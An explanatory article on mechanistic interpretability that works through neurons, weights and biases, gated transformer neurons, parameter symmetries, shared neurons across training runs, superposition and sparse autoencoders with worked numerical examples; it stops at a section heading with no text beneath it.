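# How the behaviour of deep networks arises from neurons, weights and biases

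## What neurons, weights and biases are

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input numbers represent a piece of text, and the output numbers give a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The network computes the output through a long chain of small calculations, many of them in units called neurons, after the nerve cells that inspired the idea. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the first artificial neuron in 1943. It was simple enough to work out by hand, and a modern one still is, but a present-day language model contains hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons in dozens of layers. The word "deep" refers to those layers.

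Some developers publish their models in full, so anyone can download every number and calculate the output for any text. But the numbers don't come with an explanation of what the model has learned about chemistry, how it adds two figures, or how it will respond to a request that nobody has tried. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work back from the numbers to such explanations. Clive-Griffin, Bussmann and colleagues (2026) describe the field's questions as what structure a network's parameters learn and how they compute intelligent behaviour. Researchers still disagree on where to start. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for the individual neuron, which much of the field had given up on.

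### One neuron

In its standard form a neuron computes

a = f(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, x1 to xn, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w · x multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results to give w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn. Increasing an input raises the sum if its weight is positive, lowers it if the weight is negative, and has no effect if the weight is zero. The bias b is a number added to the sum whatever the inputs are. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets their values. The result a is the neuron's activation.

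The remaining symbol, f, is the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron therefore outputs zero until w · x rises above −b, so the bias sets the threshold. Without the bend in f, each layer would compute only weighted sums. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a stack of such layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't.

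### A network that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and equals 0 otherwise, is the smallest useful demonstration of a single neuron's limits. A single neuron cannot compute it if the activation function f never decreases as its input grows, which is true of ReLU. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 while x2 stays at 0 must raise the output from 0 to 1, so w1 must be positive, and w2 must be positive for the same reason. The weighted sum is therefore larger when both inputs are 1 than when only one is, so the output cannot return to 0.

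Two hidden neurons (units that sit between the input and the output) and one output sum are enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

All four weights into the hidden neurons are 1. The first hidden neuron has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −1.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y with the bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
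| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The last column shows the output when the bias of −1 is set to 0. The two hidden neurons become identical, so y = h1 − 2·h1 = −h1, and the network just counts its inputs and negates the total. The network has nine weights and biases: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and a bias of zero at the output. Changing one of them was enough to stop it computing the original function.

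The hidden neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 responds only when both are on. Neither computes exclusive-or by itself. The network computes it by combining the two with the output weights, 1 and −2, so someone who fully understood h2 alone still wouldn't know what the network does.

A ReLU network can compute exclusive-or without biases, since ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) gives the same four answers. But a ReLU network without biases always outputs zero when every input is zero, so it cannot compute the opposite function, which equals 1 when the inputs agree. This matters below because many language models also have no biases.

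### Where neurons sit in a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that alternates two kinds of layer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. There is one such stream for each token position. If x is its current value, a typical block of the transformer performs two updates:

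x′ = x + Attention(norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(norm(x′))

The function "norm" rescales the vector before each layer uses it. Attention carries information between positions. When the model processes the word "it", for example, attention can copy in information from an earlier noun. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and contains the neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions of this layer, as does most of the literature on language models. After the final block, one last matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

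Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, no single weight connects one neuron to another as it does in the exclusive-or network. A neuron in layer 3 adds a vector to the stream. A neuron in layer 20 takes a weighted sum of the stream's contents, which by then include that vector and the contributions of every other component in between. Ignoring the rescaling, the strength of the direct connection between the two neurons is the dot product of the vector the early neuron adds and the weights the late neuron applies. The published file does not list these connections, so they have to be calculated pair by pair.

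### The gated neuron

The neurons in most recent language models take two weighted sums, instead of the one in the textbook formula. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the version known as SwiGLU, used in the Llama and OLMo model families. Each neuron has three weight vectors, all as long as the residual stream: a gate vector and an input vector, which read from the stream, and an output vector, which writes to it. With x now standing for the rescaled stream, the calculation is as follows.

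1. Take the two readings, g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x.
2. Pass the gate reading through the function Swish(g) = g · σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) lies between 0 and 1. (Many papers call the same function SiLU.)
3. Multiply the result by the other reading to get the activation, a = Swish(g) · u.
4. Add a · w_out to the residual stream.

For example, if g = 2 and u = 3, Swish(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 5.3, so the neuron adds 5.3 times its output vector. If u = −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. At g = −6 the gate is almost shut, since Swish(−6) is about −0.015. At g = −1 it is not quite shut. Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so with u = 3 the activation is about −0.8, and the neuron subtracts a small multiple of its output vector, whereas with an open gate it would add one.

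Feldhus and Kopf, working with the older ungated layer, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. That rule misses half of what a gated neuron does. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, sorts activations by the signs of both readings. Gerstner and Schütze found that the four resulting combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

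The relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes can be worked out from the weights, without running the model on any text. In one of Gerstner and Schütze's illustrations, a neuron's input and output vectors both point in the direction that stands for "the next word is *review*", while its gate vector points in the direction for "a verb comes next". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens whatever the stream already holds for or against *review*. They call this conditional enrichment, and use the term depletion when a neuron writes the opposite of what it reads. They measured the angles between the vectors in 12 models and found that enrichment dominates in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards depletion. They counted two vectors as related at a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), a threshold they describe as permissive.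 The angles can show that a neuron strengthens what it reads, but they don't identify what that is.

Published code usually stores a whole layer of neurons as three matrices. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) gives the common form:

SwiGLU(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each row of W_gate and the matching row of W_up are one neuron's two reading vectors, and the matching column of W_down is its output vector. The formula has no bias term b.

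### What sets the threshold when there is no bias

The b is missing on purpose. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports removing every bias term to make training more stable, and notes that LLaMA and PaLM had already done without them. The architecture table in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists biases as "None" for all three generations of the family up to then. Other developers have removed biases gradually. Qwen3 dropped the attention biases that Qwen2 still had, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

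A gate without a bias switches over at exactly w_gate · x = 0, but the neuron can still have a threshold of its own, because a bias is equivalent to a weight on an input that never changes. The exclusive-or network, for example, would work just as well with a third input x3 fixed at 1 and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3). A transformer can do the same whenever part of its residual stream stays roughly constant from text to text. If the stream is x = c + v, where c is the constant part and v is the part that varies, then w · x = w · c + w · v, and w · c acts as the bias b. Negative weights have a similar effect, since evidence against a pattern can hold the sum below zero until the evidence in favour outweighs it.

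Qwen3 rescales the stream with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scale to each entry. Doubling the whole stream therefore leaves the neuron's readings unchanged, because they depend on how large each component is relative to the rest of the stream at that moment. A threshold in a modern model is seldom a number that one can look up, since it depends on the weights and on what the rest of the network usually puts into the stream.

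### How many there are

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the width of the MLP. Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, has 36 layers, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists its MLP width as 12,288, so it has 442,368 neurons. The same paper lists its residual stream as 4,096 numbers wide and its size as 8.19 billion parameters. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so the neurons account for about 5.4 billion parameters, or two thirds of the model. Attention accounts for about 1.5 billion, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back account for most of the rest.

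Parameter counts and neuron counts do not always rise together. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, each with 128 experts of 768 neurons, for a total of about 4.7 million neurons. It uses only 8 experts per layer for each token, or about 295,000 neurons, which is fewer than the much smaller Qwen3-8B has.

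### How the numbers get their values

Training sets these numbers by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model in its main phase of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss for a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 0.01 if the model gave it 99%. To make the adjustments, gradient descent calculates, for all parameters at once, how much the loss would change if each one rose slightly, then moves each a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the bias of h2 in the exclusive-or network were −0.9 instead of −1. On the input (1, 1), the output would be 2 − 2 × 1.1 = −0.2 when it should be 0. If the loss is the squared error,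 0.04, its slope with respect to the bias is 0.8, and a step of 0.05 times the slope moves the bias to −0.94, closer to the right value. Qwen3's developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, adjusting billions of parameters at every step. The loss depends only on the output, so training doesn't directly reward a neuron for representing something a person could name, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

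### Two levels of description

There are two different ways to describe the same network. A micro-level description lists every neuron, connection, weight and bias, together with the rule for computing activations. For the exclusive-or network, it consists of nine numbers and three formulas. For a large model, it is a file. The repository where Qwen published the bigger Qwen3-32B holds 65.5 gigabytes. The description is complete in that anyone with the file and enough computing power can reproduce the model's calculations on any text.

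A macro-level description covers representations, algorithms, abilities or average quantities rather than individual weights. For example, "the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is a macro-level description of the small network. It is useful partly because it is also true of the bias-free version, which has quite different weights. For language models, Feldhus and Kopf similarly distinguish components, such as neurons and attention heads, from abstractions, such as circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. The statement "this neuron responds to legal clauses" describes a micro-level item in macro-level terms, and experiments are needed to test whether it is accurate.

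For exclusive-or, four lines of arithmetic are enough to get from the weights and biases to the network's behaviour, because there are only four possible inputs. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, which allows about 23 billion texts of two tokens and more than 10^51 texts of ten, too many to work through one by one. Any macro-level description of a language model therefore has to be based on a sample of its behaviour, on experiments that alter its parts, or on an argument from its weights.

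## Why different weights can give the same network

Many different sets of weights and biases can produce the same function. Some of the detail in a list of weights therefore has no effect on the network's behaviour, and anyone interpreting the weights needs to know which details these are.

### Swapping and rescaling neurons

The two hidden neurons in the exclusive-or network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), can swap places, so that the one with the bias of −1 comes first. If each keeps its own output weight, four of the nine numbers in the list change, but the output is the same sum in a different order.

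Now return to the original order, multiply the second neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.2 · ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)

When both inputs are 1, the second neuron's activation is now 10 instead of 1, and y = 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, as before. Any positive factor c would work in place of 10, because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Changing the bias from −1 to 0 broke this network, but changing it to −10 leaves the output the same if the neuron's two input weights and its output weight change to match. The size of an activation also means little without knowing the output weight that multiplies it.

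*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out both operations for a layer of any width. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings, where n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For a network with several hidden layers, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) multiplies the counts for each layer together. The number of orderings has about 45,000 digits for a single layer of Qwen3-8B and about 1.6 million digits for the whole model. Apart from rounding errors, the model would produce the same text with any of these orderings.

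Rescaling works differently in gated neurons. The gate vector has to stay as it is, because Swish(2g) does not equal 2·Swish(g), but doubling the input vector and halving the output vector leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The factor can also be negative. If the input and output vectors both change sign, so does every activation of the neuron, and the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream. Whether a gated neuron responds to a given pattern with a positive or a negative number is therefore an arbitrary result of training.

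Two networks can compute the same function even when reordering and rescaling their neurons cannot turn one into the other. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys what mathematicians have proved about this. In networks that use the S-shaped tanh function, under certain conditions, only changes to the order and signs of the neurons leave the function the same. ReLU networks can also allow other changes. For example, a ReLU neuron whose weights are all zero outputs 0 whether its bias is 0 or −1, and rescaling cannot turn a bias of 0 into −1.

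Spare neurons allow much larger differences. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) examines networks that learn a plain linear function, w · x. Two neurons can do this exactly, since ReLU(w · x) − ReLU(−w · x) = w · x. With four neurons, one can split w into any two vectors that add up to it, a + b = w, and give each its own pair:

ReLU(a · x) − ReLU(−a · x) + ReLU(b · x) − ReLU(−b · x) = (a + b) · x

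The bends cancel within each pair. Infinitely many choices of a and b work, so an individual neuron's weights can point in a very different direction from w. The solution the network reaches depends on its random starting values.

All of these networks give the same output for every possible input. Zhao and colleagues also consider weight changes that preserve the output only on a particular set of data. The bias-free network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) gives the same four answers as the original, but with both inputs at 0.5 it outputs 0 and the original outputs 1. Two language models that give the same outputs on every test text may likewise give different outputs on a new text.

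### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

Because rescaling is continuous, the weights of a trained ReLU network lie on a surface of equally good settings. In the model y = w1·w2·x, for example, the data determine only the product of the two weights. If the data follow y = x, that product must be 1, so (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all fit perfectly. These pairs lie on a curve. The direction along this curve is called flat because moving along it changes the weights but not the loss.

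The position along the curve still affects further training. Gradient descent changes w1 in proportion to w2, and w2 in proportion to w1, so for a given error a small step changes the product by an amount proportional to w1² + w2². That sum is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the same function changes about 50 times as fast from the second position. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight neurons started with identical directions and identical contributions. The neurons kept equal shares of the task when all eight also had the same relative scale between input and output weights, but took on different roles when the scales differed. Both networks ended up computing the same function.

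Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, puts a number on this kind of redundancy. It considers the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best possible, and how fast that volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. If the data determine each of d parameters separately, λ = d/2. Flat directions make λ smaller, so 2λ is an effective number of parameters.

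*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, considers the loss a²b², with a and b both between −1 and 1. Up to a constant factor, this is the loss of the two-weight model when the right output is always zero. The loss is below 0.0001 when a·b is within 0.01 of zero, which is true in about 5.6% of the square of possible values. If the loss were a² + b² instead, both a and b would have to be close to zero, and only 0.008% of the square would qualify. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for a²b² and 1 for a² + b², so by this measure the first model has one effective parameter and the second has two.

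Bayesian learning averages over all parameter settings according to how well they fit. The leading term of its generalisation error after n examples is λ/n, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains. A model with a small λ can also be compressed much more than its parameter count suggests. Large networks have many separate solutions, so *Patterning* (2026) uses a local learning coefficient, measured around one solution, to compare solutions that have the same loss.

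Language models learn by gradient descent, however, and *Math for AI safety* lists as an open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The coefficient also doesn't identify any weights that could be ignored. In y = w1·w2·x, neither weight is redundant by itself, since setting either to zero makes y zero for every x.

### Which axes the network singles out

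A model's residual stream can also be rotated without changing the model's output. This requires applying the same rotation R to every vector that enters the stream, starting with the token vectors, and to every weight vector that reads from it. Rotations preserve dot products, (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x, so every neuron receives the same weighted sum as before. This also works with RMSNorm, because a rotation does not change a vector's length and the learned scales can first be multiplied into the reading weights. So in principle, an individual entry of the stream, such as entry 17, has no more significance than any other direction.

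The same operation fails inside a layer of neurons. Suppose two ReLU neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, so they output 1 and 0. Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' own axes differ from other directions. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Each axis may carry meaning, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

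In trained models, the residual stream does not quite follow the theory. Anthropic researchers Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated evidence that some of the stream's entries stand out. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained a 12-million-parameter language model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and the effect disappeared.

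In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stream's axes carry any meaning by comparing 12 language models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models. For each stream entry in one model, they found the entry in the other whose values correlated with it most strongly, then measured the correlation again on sentences they had held back. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's stream, which preserves all distances between sentences and changes only the axes. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference to the correlations.

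A full random rotation of the axes lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and the original axes gave a higher correlation in all 12 pairs. The original axes also predicted brain scans of people reading the same sentences slightly better (0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment, 0.071 against 0.052 in the other). Tests of linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness and the pleasantness of words gave the same result on average, though not in every model.

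The researchers then searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it beat the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". A correlation of 0.27 also means that two matched entries share only about 7% of their variance. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained models and grew mostly late in training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be the cause here too, because its separate step sizes could let a few MLP neurons dominate a stream entry and pass on their own pattern of responses, but they did not test this.

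### What networks trained from different starts share

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values produce different weights and biases. Comparing these numbers one by one is pointless because the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so researchers compare the networks' activations on the same inputs. They can compare whole layers, checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other, or look for individual neurons that respond alike.

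Two networks can behave similarly without having similar layers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, and different functions with the same representation. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares 20 pairs of convolutional networks with different training histories. After 10,000 further updates under the same conditions, the average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but the two networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.7% of inputs, and their internal representations were measurably different.

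Even so, networks often learn similar representations when whole layers are compared. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a decade of findings of this similarity across networks with different starting weights, widths and designs. Larger networks seem to become more alike, at least among language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-token probabilities of larger models drew closer together late in training, while those of small models never did. De Varda and colleagues compared two training runs in models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, looking at both whole layers and individual axes. The pattern of distances between sentences, which depends on the whole layer, became steadily more alike across the runs, whereas the match between individual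 stream entries peaked early, fell and only partly recovered.

The results for neurons are more modest. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different starts. They took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that copy, and called the neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. About 5.7% of neurons qualified, but a cut-off of 0.4 raises the share to 11.3% and a cut-off of 0.6 lowers it to 2.4%. Switching off all the universal neurons reportedly changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. This result needs replication, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons.

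Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to much larger models from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, with up to about 30 billion parameters. They ran roughly 10 million tokens through each pair of models and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart anywhere in the other model. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons would therefore have 7 to 15 times as many matches, and the fraction of neurons with a match would fall to between a seventh and a third of its previous value. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches and no trend.

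An earlier study had also found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that subtracting a rotated baseline could explain this if the baseline rises with model size. Dravid and colleagues subtracted no such baseline and still saw the share shrink. But their rule for matching neurons sets no minimum correlation, so some of the matched neurons may be only loosely similar.

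Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, offer a mathematical reason why any neurons should match at all. Suppose a linear map converts one network's weighted sums into the other's, both in one layer and in the next. Each ReLU neuron that the task really uses leaves a bend at the point where its sum crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a bend, so every used neuron in the first network must have a counterpart in the second that bends in the same place. The matched fraction of the layer is then at least

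(neurons the task requires) / (neurons in the layer)

If a task needed 1,000 neurons, the theorem would guarantee matches for only about 8% of the neurons in a layer of 12,288. The exact version also assumes a perfect linear map, which real networks never have, though Yamins and Nayebi derive approximate versions. Their result is strongest for networks with no more neurons than the task needs, and the linear example above shows how freely extra neurons can vary.

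*Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that in four image models, the more selectively a neuron responded, the more closely it resembled its best match in another model. The relationship also held in GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama, but more weakly. This weaker relationship, together with the large advantage of the best rotation over the original axes, suggests that much of what independently trained language models share lies in directions that combine many neurons.

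## How concepts are spread over many neurons

In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons rather than to a single neuron, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many concepts. Suppose two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, represent "this text is French" by the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and "this text is legal" by (0.8, −0.6). A French legal text produces the sum of the two, (1.4, 0.2). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but a later neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 can still detect French, because 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1. For a legal text in English, the same neuron gets 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

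### Features as directions

Each of these patterns is a direction in the space of possible activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks generally represent features this way, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so the feature itself can be a complicated function of the input, as "this text is legal" surely is.

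*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one argument for the hypothesis. A neuron computes a weighted sum, so it can read a feature stored as a direction in a single step, whereas other ways of storing the feature would need several layers to decode. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, also provide evidence. In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", although later studies have questioned how reliable such examples are.

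The word "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues used it to mean a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they concede that this definition is slightly circular. They didn't limit features to properties that people can understand, because that would exclude useful properties that nobody has understood yet.

The French and legal directions are perpendicular, which is why neither disturbs the other. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates some overlap could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, and this is what researchers call superposition. (They dispute whether polysemantic neurons are evidence of it, as the next section explains.)

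### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a model small enough to solve by hand. Its input x lists the strengths of several features, each between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and the model then tries to rebuild the original list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five features and two dimensions, W has five columns, one for each feature's direction in the plane. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between these columns, so they measure how much each pair of features overlaps. Suppose the columns all have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. Each column's dot product is 1 with itself, cos 72° = 0.309 with each of its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.809 with each of the other two.

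The table shows what happens with a bias of −0.309 on every output. The "sum" columns give WᵀWx, before the bias and ReLU.

| Feature | Angle | Sum, only 1 active | Output | Sum, 1 and 3 active | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

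When only feature 1 is active, ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, and the bias cancels the two false signals of 0.309 each. The bias also lowers the true signal from 1 to 0.691. Making all five directions about 20% longer and lowering the bias to −0.447 would bring the true signal back to 1.

The scheme fails when features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, are both active at full strength. Both disappear from the output, and feature 2, which lies between them, appears instead. This happens because the two directions add up to a vector of length 0.618 pointing exactly along feature 2, so h is the same as if feature 2 alone were active at a strength of 0.618. Any formula that computes the output from h alone would therefore give the same result in both cases.

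Some combinations still give the right outputs. If two neighbours such as features 1 and 2 are active, both have a sum of 1.309 and an output of 1, and the other three outputs are 0. The five neighbouring pairs work, and the other five pairs fail. How much these failures matter depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, about a fifth of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. At 1%, the share falls to about a fiftieth. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together. Many features of language may be like this, since very few passages are about any given person or chemical.

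Training produced the same trade-off. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important of the five perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because positive and negative overlaps both caused errors. With ReLU, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps.

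Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also chose the toy model's features and so know exactly what those features are, an advantage that nobody studying a language model has.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to try to find a model's features when they are unknown. It is a separate network, which they train on the model's activation vectors. Given one of these vectors, h, the autoencoder does the following:

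1. The encoder computes a strength for every entry in a large dictionary of candidate features, f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e). The dictionary usually has many times more entries than h has dimensions.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the features that are active, ĥ = b_d + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …, where d1 is the direction of the first feature, and so on.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce |h − ĥ|² + λ(f1 + f2 + …), which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength.

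The autoencoder needs the penalty because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways. In the pentagon, the vector of length 0.618 along feature 2 can be rebuilt from feature 2 at a strength of 0.618, or from features 1 and 3 at a strength of 1 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but their total strengths are 0.618 and 2, so the penalty selects the first. This is the wrong answer if features 1 and 3 were the active ones. The autoencoder therefore depends, as superposition does, on features seldom occurring together.

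The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the value of f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf is 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the autoencoder outputs 0.9. Newer designs avoid this by directly limiting the number of active features. TopK keeps the k strongest, BatchTopK allows an average of k per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

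Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) brought the method into wide use with *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. They examined a run with 4,096 features most closely and argued that the typical feature in it was interpretable. They also described several features that had specific effects on the model's output and did not correspond to any neuron. These effects were a partly independent check on the interpretations, because the autoencoder had learned only from the activations, with no information about how the model used them.

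Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method, an autoencoder whose encoder resembles an ordinary MLP layer. More powerful algorithms could find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model itself cannot read. The researchers left open whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are just a convenient description. Other teams scaled the method up to much larger models, including GPT-4. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

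### Whether the features belong to the network

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They argue that researchers have often failed to distinguish four achievements: recovering the features that are really there, describing a feature accurately, showing that the network uses it, and completing a practical task. An autoencoder can succeed at any of these and fail at the others.

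The first can only be tested directly on artificial data, where the right answer is known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder was given the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match, even though its reconstructions captured about 67% of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

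TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, where nobody knows how many features are active. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

Korznikov and colleagues compared, on real activations, ordinary autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. One version had to keep each feature's direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. It also did as well on a test of targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French. But these directions were only partly random, because training could still determine up to 36% of each one's squared length. With completely random directions, the score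 for edits dropped from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and the reconstructions captured 58% of the variance instead of 85%. Training therefore improves on random directions, but the standard tests measure the improvement poorly. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on the method.

#### Features in random transformers

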